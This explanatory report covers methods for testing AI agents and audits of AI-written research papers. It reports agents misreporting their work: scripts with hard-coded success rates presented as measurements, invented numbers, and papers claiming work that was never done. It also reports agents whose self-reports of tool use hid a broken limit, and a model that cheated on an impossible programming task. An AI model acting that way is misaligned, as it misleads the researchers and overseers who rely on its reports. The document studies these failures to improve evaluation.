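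Suppose the baseline score is *b*, the intervention reaches a fraction *q* of cases, and it raises the score in those cases by *d* on average. The other cases score as they would have anyway. The treatment arm, the group of runs that should receive the intervention, then has an average of

*q*(*b* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)*b* = *b* + *qd*,

so the measured difference from the baseline is *q* × *d*.

Take a tool that adds 10 percentage points when an agent uses it, and suppose that agents use it in a tenth of cases. The expected difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. With 200 cases per arm and a 50% baseline, the standard error of the difference is

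√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 200) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points. The noise is five times the size of the effect, and the arm with the tool will score lower than the baseline about 42% of the time. A standard significance test would detect the improvement in only about 5.5% of such experiments, hardly more than the 5% in which it would raise a false alarm over a useless tool. If every agent had used the tool, the test would have detected the 10 points about half the time.

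Collecting more data is an inefficient fix, because the number of cases needed grows with 1/*q*², where *q* is the share of cases in which the tool is used. An 80% chance of detecting the full 10-point effect requires about 390 cases per arm, while the same chance of detecting the diluted 1-point effect requires about 39,000. Finding out why the tool is rarely used takes much less work.

The fraction shrinks quickly when an experiment depends on several such choices. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent that independently opens each of four relevant skills with probability 0.6 opens all four only about 13% of the time. Baseline cases can also receive some of the treatment, perhaps because the agents find the same information another way. If that happens in a fraction *q*₀ of them, the measured difference is (*q* − *q*₀) × *d*.

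An intervention may also be applied to every case, but at a fraction of its intended strength. When Pulici and colleagues merged *N* adapters into one, their code multiplied each by 1/*N*² instead of 1/*N*. With 32 adapters, each had 1/1,024 of its original strength instead of 1/32. The merged adapter kept 82% of the separate adapters' score with four documents and 62% with 32. The team attributed this smooth decline to merging itself, but a correctly scaled merge showed that the scaling error explained the entire decline.

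### Sakana's AI Scientist and the number that stayed at 2

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a research agent that also comes up with its own ideas. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave it a small, human-written program that learns to predict film ratings and asked for ways to save energy. The agent edited the program through a coding assistant called Aider, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

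One of the ideas the team supplied was e-fold cross-validation. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into *k* parts and trains the model *k* times, each time holding back a different part for testing, then averages the *k* test scores to estimate how good the model is. E-fold cross-validation is designed to give a reliable estimate from fewer rounds by setting the number of rounds, *e*, during the run.

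The agent planned to try *e* = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept *e* at 2. A loop like this one has the same fault:

```python
def cross_validate(data, e=2):
    ...

for e in [2, 3, 4, 5]:
    results[e] = cross_validate(data)     # e never reaches the function
```

The agent also failed to re-run the k-fold baseline. Its results made e-fold cross-validation look better than k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because e-fold can save computation but by design can't improve performance. The value of *e* was stuck at 2, so the experiment also couldn't show how the choice of *e* affects the estimate.

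The agent had five rounds to edit the program. It added 818 characters in the first round, and the program's length did not change in the other four. Five of the agent's twelve experiments failed because of coding errors and never became papers, but the e-fold experiment ran, so the agent wrote it up.

The agent produced seven papers at an average cost of $6, and four contained wrong or invented numbers. One claimed that an algorithm was more energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. Two runs of an unchanged program could easily differ by a second. The agent used GPT-4o, which is an old model by now, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents, but leaving a variable stuck at its default is an easy mistake for any programmer.

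### Forty-one turns without the tool

An intervention can fail to happen even when every line of code is correct. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a benchmark that tests whether a tool helps coding agents in large codebases by comparing agents that have the tool with agents that don't. One candidate task passed every check that Jarmak could make without running an agent on it. An agent with access to the tool then worked on the task for 41 turns without calling the tool.

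Both arms had effectively received the same treatment on that task, so comparing them could not show whether the tool made a difference. Jarmak removed the task from the tool comparison, though such a task can still measure how capable an agent is overall.

Two studies by Jarmak's team tested whether a retrieval tool, which searches code for relevant passages, helps an agent. In one, which covered many repositories, agents with the tool did slightly better. In the other, agents without it had both a higher score and a higher score per dollar. The team chose tasks and enforced use of the tool differently in the two studies. Jarmak presents them as an illustration, not as evidence about retrieval.

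Dilution alone can't explain the opposite results, because *qd* always has the same sign as *d*. Chance or the different tasks might explain them. Another possible explanation is that an unused tool does some harm, because its description takes up part of the prompt. If offering the tool changes the score by *c* when the agent ignores it, the measured difference becomes *qd* + (1 − *q*)*c*. With *q* = 0.1, *d* = 10 and *c* = −2, the difference is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 points, so a tool that helps when used appears slightly harmful.

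### Checking that the change arrived

An intervention check is evidence from the run itself that the intervention reached the intended computation. It can start by confirming that something changed. *AblateCell* (2026) presents an agent that removes components from biology software to find out which ones matter. The agent reports a failure if it hasn't altered any file. Without this safeguard, an agent might rerun the original program and conclude that the component contributes nothing. About half of the AblateCell agent's failures came from difficulty matching a component named in a paper to lines of code.

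Jarmak argues that experiments should log each use of a tool, because an agent may ignore a tool that the settings record as enabled. The log should count the calls and record their arguments, how much text came back and when it reached the agent. The same approach works for prompts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) counts the requests whose final text differs because of the change under test. Dividing that count by the total number of requests gives a *q* for prompts.

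These counts should come from the log, not the agent's own account. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) checked 1,902 trials both ways. The agents' reports of their tool use met the conditions the researchers had set in advance, but the actual records showed that the agents had broken a limit on tool use.

A tested change can fail to reach the agent at several points, so counting only one of them may not be enough. *Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) studied a harness designed to give a coding agent guidance before it first edits a file. The study separately recorded whether a run was assigned guidance, a request qualified for it, the trigger fired, the guidance arrived, and the source files changed. Only 15 of 76 runs changed any Python source. The guidance arrived before the first edit in all 15, but the order could not be checked in the other 61 because they made no such edit.

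**Compare the model with and without the change.** For a steering hook, this takes a few lines:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    plain = model(tokens).logits
    handle = model.layers[20].mlp.register_forward_hook(steer)
    steered = model(tokens).logits
    handle.remove()
print((steered - plain).abs().max())     # 0.0 means the hook did nothing
```

The logits are the scores used to select the model's next token. The program prints 0.0 when the hook lacks a `return` line. The equivalent check in training compares the weights before and after one update. *torchtest2* instead checks whether the model can learn a single batch of examples almost perfectly. The model with the frozen final layer failed this check, and the corrected model passed.

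A difference in a model's behaviour shows only that the tested change had some effect, not that it had the intended one. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter listed for Llama 3.1 that had been trained on Llama 3, an earlier model. It visibly changed the newer model's behaviour, but not in a meaningful way. Including it in a merge raised the measured damage to the model's arithmetic from 9.2 points to 21.7. They therefore also require that the adapter's declared base model exactly match the one in the experiment. Only 7.5% of a random sample of 80 public adapters passed both this check and the size check.

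With the intervention's strength set to zero, the result should match the baseline exactly, as long as the random seed is the same. A mismatch means that the added code does something besides the intervention. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) required this match for switches that degrade parts of an agent system.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found a bug through a related check in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They edited models to stop them asking needless questions, such as which draft to send when there was only one. Before reading any score for an edited model, they checked that the evaluation harness reproduced the unedited model's earlier behaviour. For one model it did not, because the harness failed to stop at the end of the model's turn. The name of the next speaker was added to the reply, so "ACTION: d1" became "ACTION: d1user". This made the unedited model look worse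 than it was and every edit look better. Their checks and audits found five harness bugs, two of which would have "manufactured a conclusion".

Small mismatches that look like noise can come from a bug. Pulici and colleagues found differences between repeated scores because some of their saved results came from runs with a repetition penalty and others from runs without it. They had at first blamed the imprecise arithmetic of a compressed model. Under a single configuration, all 150 scores repeated exactly.

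A hook that does nothing passes the zero-strength test, because it reproduces the baseline at every strength. The experimenter therefore also needs to test an extreme setting that must have an effect. For example, a learning rate a thousand times too high should wreck the training, and a prompt that demands the word "banana" in every reply should make the word appear often.

| | Strength zero | Extreme strength |
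|---|---|---|
| Working intervention | same as baseline | large change |
| Inert intervention | same as baseline | same as baseline |
| Intervention with a stray side effect | differs from baseline | usually a large change |

In *Breaking Bad* (2026), a model cheated on an impossible programming task in 97% of runs. The researchers then subtracted a vector associated with a task going badly. At strengths of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, cheating fell to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. This steady decline is good evidence that the subtraction took effect. But at 0.5 the model could hardly recognise failure at all, and the researchers treated only strengths up to 0.25 as changing its behaviour without impairing it. Testing an extreme strength can show that the code applies the intervention, but it provides little evidence of what the intervention does at moderate strengths.

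### When two arms give identical numbers

If a tested change never takes effect, the scores with and without it are identical, and a researcher may take this as a clear sign that the change doesn't matter. For example, if a program is meant to vary *e* in e-fold cross-validation but runs it four times with *e* = 2 and the same seed, it gets the same answer each time, and the paper might report that the method is robust to the choice of *e*.

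Two independent arms of 200 cases, each with a 50% success rate, will have the same number of successes about 4% of the time, so equal totals alone are weak evidence of a bug. If all 200 replies are also the same word for word, the change probably never reached the model. Identical multiple-choice answers are weaker evidence than identical written replies, since a small change can shift the model's probabilities without altering which letter is most likely. Detecting such a shift requires comparing the probabilities to many decimal places.

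Two arms of an experiment can score differently even when the tested change never took effect. If the model picks its words at random and each arm uses a different seed, the replies will differ anyway. An agent that sees only the scores, such as 50.0% and 51.0%, can't tell this random variation from a small real effect.

### Why not just drop the cases it missed?

When the log shows that most agents ignored a tool, analysing only the runs that used it can introduce a new error, because agents don't choose at random when to use the tool.

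Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks, which an agent solves 80% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it solves 30% of the time. The baseline score is (48 + 12) / 100 = 60%. The agent then tries a useless tool on 10 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Those 40 runs have an expected score of (8 + 9) / 40 = 42.5%. Comparing them with the baseline for all 100 tasks makes the tool appear to lower the score by 17.5 points.

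The bias can also favour the tool. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied coding agents after software had shortened the record of their earlier work. Some had a tool for recovering what was missing, and 46% to 74% of runs used it, depending on the version. In every version, runs that used the tool kept to the earlier plan more often than runs that didn't. The tool may have helped, or agents that still remembered the plan may have been more likely to look things up.

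Restricting both arms to the same tasks removes the difference in difficulty but not all of the bias. An agent might call the tool only after a bad start, so the remaining treatment runs would all have started badly, while the baseline runs would include both good and bad starts. Choosing the tasks in a separate pilot avoids this. Jarmak insists that researchers fix the exclusion rule before looking at outcomes, because otherwise they can keep dropping tasks until the tool outperforms the baseline. Lee and colleagues plan to keep every trial in its assigned arm, even when the agent opens the wrong skill.

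Excluding a run is safer when the experimenter's software, rather than the agent, failed to apply the change. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a test of attacks on agents, checks each control run before adding up the results and marks it invalid if the intervention was missing or unverifiable. Excluding runs can still bias the results if the software fails more often on certain cases, such as those with long prompts.

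The alternative is to keep all the cases and report *q* alongside the measured difference. That difference is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the tool. Dividing the difference by *q* estimates the effect of using the tool, provided that the offer alone does nothing, but the standard error must also be divided by *q*. In the example with 200 cases per arm, a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 5 becomes an estimated effect of 10 points with a standard error of 50.

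## How often do audits of AI-written papers find wrong or unfaithful code?

In 2026, several teams checked the code behind batches of papers written by AI research agents. They mostly counted mismatches between the code and the method described in the paper, rather than silent bugs. The share of papers whose text did not match the code ranged from 0% for one agent to 100% for others.

### FabScore

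Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, checked 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers that came with code. A claim was a single number from a table or results section, or the label of a figure. A coding agent, Claude Code, worked through each paper in four stages:

1. It listed the claims.
2. It read the paper, the code and any saved logs, and settled the claims it could without running anything.
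3. It ran the code for the claims that remained.
4. It gave each claim a verdict.

FabScore gives each claim one of six verdicts. A claim can be verified, unverifiable because the relevant code is missing, or unverifiable because the evidence is inconclusive. The other three verdicts are kinds of "fabrication". In a data fabrication, the code uses different data from the data in the paper. In an experiment fabrication, the code carries out a different procedure. In a result fabrication, the paper reports a different number from the one the code produces. When a claim has several of these faults, FabScore records only the earliest in that order.

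FabScore counts any such discrepancy as a "fabrication", including an honest mistake. It labeled 21.2% of the claims as fabrications: 16.8% were experiment fabrications, 3.0% result fabrications and 1.4% data fabrications. It verified 50.0% of the claims and could not settle the other 28.8%.

Most result fabrications are reporting errors. In 85.9% of them, the number in the paper conflicts with a saved log, which means that the code may have worked perfectly well. In one paper, the results file recorded a difference of 2.2 percentage points and the text gave about 10. Silent bugs are more likely to be among the 1,174 experiment fabrications, which a language model sorted by cause:

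| Cause | Share of the 1,174 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated or hard-coded values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% | 7.5% |
| A formula or metric gives wrong values | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| The steps or their order differ from the paper's description | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| A model or dataset was unavailable | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| A bug makes the code run incorrectly | 3.5% | 0.6% |

Wrong formulas and code bugs come closest to the definition of a silent bug. Together they account for about 323 claims, or 4.6% of the total. Including steps that differ from the paper's description raises the figure to 7.8%, though these could be either bugs or unreported changes of plan.

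The hard-coded values are mostly deliberate placeholders presented as measurements, rather than coding mistakes. In one paper, the evaluation script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5% as the share of attempts that reached the goal. Another script contained made-up scores and the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data", which shows that the agent intended to write a placeholder.

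The 4.6% is a rough figure because the model that sorted the causes had also helped to draw up the list, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of its sorting. They did have people check the broader labels, and when those people agreed that a claim was a fabrication, they also agreed with FabScore on which of the three kinds it was 83.8% of the time.

The share of claims also doesn't show how many bugs there were, because one faulty metric function can make every number in a table wrong. The faults cluster heavily, since 75 of the 144 papers had no fabrications. If each of the roughly 48 claims in a paper had an independent 21.2% chance of being a fabrication, only about one paper in 100,000 would have none. The 323 claims could come from a few dozen faulty programs or fewer.

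Six AI researchers checked every fabrication that FabScore reported in 30 of the papers, with two people on each. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications that FabScore missed, because reading everything would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues do not report recall.

The researchers also ran FabScore on the same 30 papers with OpenAI's Codex in place of Claude Code. Codex reported 337 fabrications, and the researchers confirmed 270 of them. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 of those 270, and its recall was at most 53% (142/270). The true rate in the full set could then be well above 21.2%.

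**Differences between sources.** The papers came from three automated research systems and one conference. The share of papers with at least one fabrication was

- 10.0% for FARS, a system from 2026;
- 43.3% for the AI Scientist, the Sakana agent that left *e* at 2;
- 50.0% for MLR-Agent, a system from 2025;
- 59.3% for accepted papers at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author;
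- 81.5% for rejected papers at the same conference.

The newest system did best, but the results don't show steady progress over time. The AI Scientist, the oldest system, did better than MLR-Agent, probably because it started from human-written code and fixed datasets. The AI Scientist had no data fabrications.

The Agents4Science papers contained 883 of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, so the table of causes largely describes one conference. People took part in that work, and the models used are mostly unknown, so an agent may not have written all the faulty code. Of the 54 conference papers, 38 (70.4%) had at least one fabrication. That isn't the rate for the whole conference, because Chen and colleagues took every accepted paper with code and then sampled an equal number of rejected ones.

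### Right score, wrong method

A paper can report a correct number but misdescribe the method that produced it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 75 papers from five AI research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as finding a cheap way to copy data between cloud regions. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

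A language model compared each paper's method section with the submitted code in several runs, and the majority verdict determined whether they matched. The standard was lenient, since a paper could leave out or simplify details and failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm.

Meng and colleagues found that the method matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers from AutoResearchClaw. It matched in 5 from DeepScientist, 5 from the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, 12 from AI-Researcher, and 14 from ScientistOne, which Meng and colleagues built themselves.

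AutoResearchClaw has this record because the part that writes the paper never receives the program's logic. The system works in 23 stages, writing code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23. The paper-writing part has to infer the method from information about the experiments, and it invents names for algorithms. One paper described a beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions open at once, when the code used a simple greedy rule. ScientistOne's one failure was similar. The paper described a solver with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the program was a fixed routing rule that never called a language model.

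In these examples the program may have worked correctly and the paper is wrong, so a high mismatch rate here is poor evidence of a high bug rate. DeepScientist's reported score held up in 11 of the 12 papers where Meng and colleagues could rerun the program, although its method descriptions matched the code in only a third of its papers. The problems also came with their own scoring programs, so an agent had less chance to introduce a bug into the metric.

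Some of the scores that did not reproduce are closer to silent bugs. Two programs from Sakana's system tuned their own settings only if a certain environment variable had the right value. It had a different value when Meng and colleagues reran the programs, so they used their default settings without warning, and one scored 22.34 instead of 26.26. The intervention never took effect, but this happened in the auditors' run rather than the agent's. In four other papers from the same system, the component that wrote the paper reported a score from another version of the program, which was sometimes more flattering and sometimes just different.

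The comparison between systems has limitations. ScientistOne has a component that checks claims against their sources before the paper is finished, which is very similar to what the audit tests. People verified all the flagged scores, but only a sample of the verdicts on methods. Meng and colleagues advise leaving Sakana's system out of the comparison of methods, because its submitted files mixed the solution with tuning and record-keeping code that interfered with the judge's assessment. Without it, the code matched the described method in 20 of the 45 papers from the three remaining rivals.

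Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, found the same gap between scores and methods in a different kind of work. They audited repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that takes published machine-learning papers, gets their code running and tries to improve the results. Humans therefore wrote the original version of much of the code. Three Claude models searched each repository for places where the code did not support the agent's report. Three coauthors then checked every candidate and reviewed the repositories where the models had found nothing.

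Of 96 repositories, 28 had at least one problem. The most common, with 10 cases, was an implementation that differed substantially from the description. In 7 cases, test data or labels leaked into training or tuning. When unintended, such leakage is a classic silent bug, because the code runs normally and the score goes up. In 4 cases the code did not use settings as claimed, and in another 4, methods were missing altogether. Only one repository had hard-coded results. Six other problems, such as missing software dependencies or exposed credentials, have little to do with whether the code matches the report.

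The auditors also reran the experiments and reproduced the reported numbers for 33 repositories. The code did not match the claims in 8 of those 33 (24%) and in 20 of the 63 that did not reproduce (32%). These rates are close, so a reproduced number is weak evidence that the code does what the report claims. In one repository, the report credited an improvement to a feature based on each person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment. The code ran without trouble but used a different technique.

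Failure to reproduce a result is not good evidence of a bug either. One repository's reported score was 32.24, but the auditors could get only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so they could not run the full procedure.

### Human readers with the code and logs

FARS had the lowest rate in FabScore, but it looks worse in an audit by human reviewers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran their system for 417 hours, and it wrote 166 machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers received the code, logs and raw outputs for each paper they reviewed, and wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers.

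At least one reviewer reported an integrity violation in 39 of those 140 papers (27.9%). Reviewers were instructed to report deception or conflicts with the recorded evidence, not ordinary weaknesses in method. But the list of violations went well beyond code and included nonexistent references, false claims of novelty and contradictions between tables.

One category on the list covers methods that don't exist or that differ materially from the code, such as a paper that describes one model when the program runs another. Reviewers described this problem in 22 reviews (7.8%) and counted it as a violation in 20. They described flawed experimental designs, including data leakage and unequal comparisons, in 64 reviews (22.7%), but reported a violation in only 22 of these. A reviewer has to decide whether a leak is misconduct or a mistake, and a silent bug is by definition a mistake. The 27.9%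 therefore probably leaves out some bugs that reviewers noticed but listed only as weaknesses.

FabScore found fabrications in 3 of 30 FARS papers. If the true rate were 27.9%, a random sample of 30 would contain three or fewer such papers about 2% of the time, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The broader list of violations behind the 27.9% figure must explain some of it. FabScore may also have missed some fabrications, since its recall is unknown.

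The reviewers did not agree much. They made 47 reports of violations across 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a report from only one reviewer, although two thirds of the 140 papers had two or three reviewers. Either individual reviewers missed a lot or they had different standards for what counts as a violation. *FARS* lists two of its own authors among its named reviewers.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares agents more cleanly. It introduces ResearchArena, a minimal setup in which three off-the-shelf coding agents choose an idea, run the experiments and write the paper with little guidance. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117.

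A manual audit found that papers did not match the agent's files in 5% of cases for Codex running GPT-5.4 (about 2 papers) and 77% for Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5 (about 30 papers). Both agents had the same topics and guidance, so most of this gap must come from the agents themselves. The audit also found invented results and experiments too small to support their conclusions. A mismatch between a paper and its files can involve invention, misreporting, faulty code or any mixture of these.

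For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read all the code that agents committed in two research projects, along with the raw model calls. They found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a good score without doing the work. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. However, two papers are far too few to estimate a rate, and the review looked for cheating rather than bugs.

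### Into the Unknown

One of the strictest audits covered the most recent agents. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nearly all of the scientists had ties to US national laboratories. The 15 projects were in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each project, starting from the original paper with its code and data, which gave 135 submissions.

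Every submission then went through an integrity check, whose criteria included whether the numbers in the paper could be traced to the logs and whether the method matched the code. The agents knew the rules in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra judged each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed. A submission failed if it missed any criterion.

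Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed. Of the 114 that failed, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, which is 79% of the failures and 67% of all submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. A submission could have several of these faults. Two presented hard-coded results as if the code had computed them, so hard-coding played a much smaller role than in FabScore's older papers.

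Agents again differed widely. None of GPT-6-Astra's 15 submissions had a mismatch between paper and code. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each had mismatches in 5 submissions, and the other six agents had them in 11 to 15. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had them in every submission.

GPT-6-Astra was thus both the judge and the agent with the best result, which looks suspicious. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It ranked the groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight models) in the same order, which counts against simple favouritism, but it passed twice as many submissions. The ranking may therefore be fairly robust, but the pass rate of 21 in 135 depends heavily on the judge.

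We can't tell from the original scientists' reviews which judge was right. The scientists read some of the papers and compared their assessments with the first judge's. But Lee and colleagues asked them whether each paper met its goal, what its main weaknesses were and how good the science was, not whether the code matched the text.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke down the first judge's verdicts by criterion. Criteria about whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those about hard-coded values failed 1% of the time. Many of the mismatches were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine, a difference that would hardly matter. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. This is an inert intervention, and it could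 invalidate a conclusion.

They then traced individual numbers by hand. In a sample of 18 submissions, 53 numbers lacked proper support, and 47 of these appeared in the agent's files but referred to something else. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another credited the new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. In a third, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Searching an agent's files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors. The experiment code may not be at fault, since it could have computed every value correctly before the agent copied the wrong one into the paper.

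### Comparing the audits

| Audit | Sample | What counted as a fault | Who judged | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (FabScore) | 6,978 claims in 144 papers | A number conflicts with the data, code or results | Coding agent | 21.2% of claims, 48% of papers |
| Meng and colleagues (ScientistOne) | 75 papers | The paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm | Language model | 7% to 80% of papers, by system |
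| Shen and colleagues | 96 repositories | The code does not support the report, or test data leaks | People, with models suggesting candidates | 29% of repositories |
| Tang and colleagues (FARS) | 140 papers | Deception or conflict with the evidence, including false references | Volunteer reviewers | 28% of papers |
| *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (ResearchArena) | 117 papers | The paper does not match the agent's files | People | 5% (Codex) and 77% (Kimi Code) of papers |
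| Lee and colleagues (Into the Unknown) | 135 papers | Any mismatch between paper and code under the integrity criteria | Language model | 67% of papers, 0% to 100% by agent |

The choice of agent makes the biggest visible difference. Within ResearchArena and Into the Unknown, all the agents had the same tasks and auditors, yet their rates of wrong or unfaithful code ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. An average over nine agents therefore doesn't represent any one of them, and adding another weak agent would raise it.

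The audits also use different thresholds for a fault. The paper that claimed ten seeds and used nine is at fault under the rules of Into the Unknown, but it would pass the ScientistOne audit, which ignores any discrepancy smaller than a different algorithm. If both audits had used the same threshold, the gap between their results could have been quite different.

Checking each paper against more criteria also makes a clean record less likely. Into the Unknown applied an average of 17.6 integrity criteria to each submission. GPT-6-Astra met 97.8% of its criteria. If it had met each criterion with that probability, independently of the others, it would be expected to meet all of them in about 67% of its papers (0.978^17.6). It did so in 11 of 15 (73%). If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, the number of passes across all agents would have risen from 21 to 31.

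Auditors also have to decide how to count work they can't check. Chen and colleagues kept unverifiable claims in the total. Counting only the 71.2% of claims that could be checked would raise the fabrication rate from 21.2% to about 30%. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of their 188 repositories, mostly because a dataset or trained model was missing. The rate for all 188 would be 15% if every excluded repository were sound and 64% if every one were faulty. Their 29% applies only to repositories complete enough to audit, which may well have been prepared more carefully than the rest.

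The type of task also matters, although its effect is harder to separate from other factors. An agent that has to simulate a plasma or invent a new metric has more chances to make a mistake, and more to describe afterwards, than one that improves an existing program and can rely on code that people have already tested.

### Why a mismatch rate is not a bug rate

Some of the faults in the table are errors in the paper, not in the code. When AutoResearchClaw gives a greedy rule the name of a more sophisticated algorithm, or a baseline's score appears in the wrong row of a table, correcting the paper fixes the problem and the score stays the same. Other faults are shortcuts the agent took knowingly, such as the success rate of 0.85 with added noise. Counting both kinds makes the mismatch rate higher than the rate of silent bugs.

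The audits can also undercount bugs. Suppose an agent's training code contains the gradient-accumulation bug, and the paper correctly states that the effective batch size was 32. An auditor would find gradient accumulation with the right settings in the code, and rerunning it would give the same loss as in the paper. FabScore could then mark the claim as verified. The code behind the half of all claims that it did verify may therefore contain any number of silent bugs, provided that the code produces the same wrong number every time and the paper does not contradict it.

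Every rate in the table could fall if agents wrote their papers by reading their own code, even if nobody fixed any bugs of this kind.

The 4.6% from FabScore could overstate the share of results with silent bugs, because it includes some deliberate simplifications and counts one bug many times. It could also understate the share, because it leaves out buggy results that both the paper and a rerun would confirm.

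FabScore, the ScientistOne audit and Into the Unknown do not show whether agents write worse experiment code than people do, because they covered only AI-written papers. Human researchers also describe their methods inaccurately and forget to update a paper after changing the code. For a fair comparison, the same auditors would have to apply the same rules to human-written papers with public code, preferably without knowing who wrote each paper.

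## How faithfully do coding agents implement published machine learning methods?

An audit of an agent's paper compares the code with the agent's own description of it, and both can be wrong. When an agent implements someone else's published method, researchers can compare its work with the original code, description or results. In 2025, the best models got less than half of such work right. Agents from 2026 reproduce most of the published numbers in some tests, but they leave out parts of a method, cut training short and guess at details that the paper omits.

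### Three ways to measure faithfulness

One way to measure how faithfully a model implements a published method is to remove a piece of the paper's original code, ask the model to rewrite it, and run unit tests that compare the two versions on the same inputs. A wrong version passes if the inputs don't trigger the fault. For example, the gradient-accumulation bug would pass a test that uses only micro-batches of equal length. The tests also use the original code as the standard, so if it contains that bug, a correct rewrite fails and a rewrite with the same bug passes.

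Another way to check an implementation is to break the paper into a rubric, a list of small requirements, and have a language model decide which ones the agent's work meets. A rubric can cover a whole project and give partial credit. But a model that grades code by reading it can overlook the same things as the agent that wrote it. For example, a steering hook that is missing its `return` line looks almost the same as one that works.

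The third way is to run the agent's code and compare its results with the published ones. Nobody has to read the code, but the comparison can go wrong in both directions. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method lowers a language model's perplexity from 20.5 to 20.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Two agents try to reproduce the 20.1:

- The first agent's code has a bug that keeps the new method from taking effect. It trains the baseline by accident and gets 20.5, which is only 2% away from the published figure. A benchmark that accepts anything within 5% passes it.
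- The second agent implements everything correctly. The test text has 1,000 words, which the model splits into 1,300 tokens, and the total loss is 3,000. The authors averaged over words and got e^(3,000/1,000) ≈ 20.1, but their paper doesn't say so. The agent averages over tokens and gets e^(3,000/1,300) ≈ 10.05. It fails by a wide margin, although its model is exactly as good as theirs.

A tolerance of 1% would catch the first agent, but it would also reject many correct programs, because results from training runs with different seeds usually differ by more than that.

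### The benchmarks of 2025

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without looking at the authors' code. The agents are graded with rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write, which contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total. When an agent finishes, its script runs again on a fresh machine, which helps to separate computed results from numbers the agent typed in. A model then judges whether the code appears to implement each component, whether each experiment ran and whether the results agree with the paper. The final score is a weighted average of these judgements.

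The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. The agents did little experimenting, and their final scripts were allowed up to 12 hours but ran for 5.5 minutes on average.

PaperBench has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code appears correct and never runs it. If a rubric weights the code, the run and the result equally, plausible code that crashes would score 33% on the full benchmark and 100% on Code-Dev. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores on the two variants were only weakly correlated (r = 0.48). A PaperBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the variant, the papers and the judge. The original judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders. When a submission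 was too long to read whole, the judge read only the ten files it ranked most relevant.

*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gave models more help. It tested over 30 models on 212 gaps in the code of 20 recent papers. Each model received the paper and the surrounding code in a single prompt, and unit tests compared its answer with the authors' version. Even the best models implemented less than 40% of the code correctly. Hua and colleagues found that the models had little trouble with basic Python syntax and struggled mainly to write code that did what the algorithm required. Code with that kind of error can easily still run. Scores dropped sharply on the 13 papers published after the models' training data ended.

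*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoExperiment, which tests agents' code by comparing its results with those of the original code. Kim and colleagues took the code for four papers, removed one or more of 85 functions and deleted all numerical results from the papers' text. An agent had to rewrite the missing functions, run the experiments and get every result within 5% of the original.

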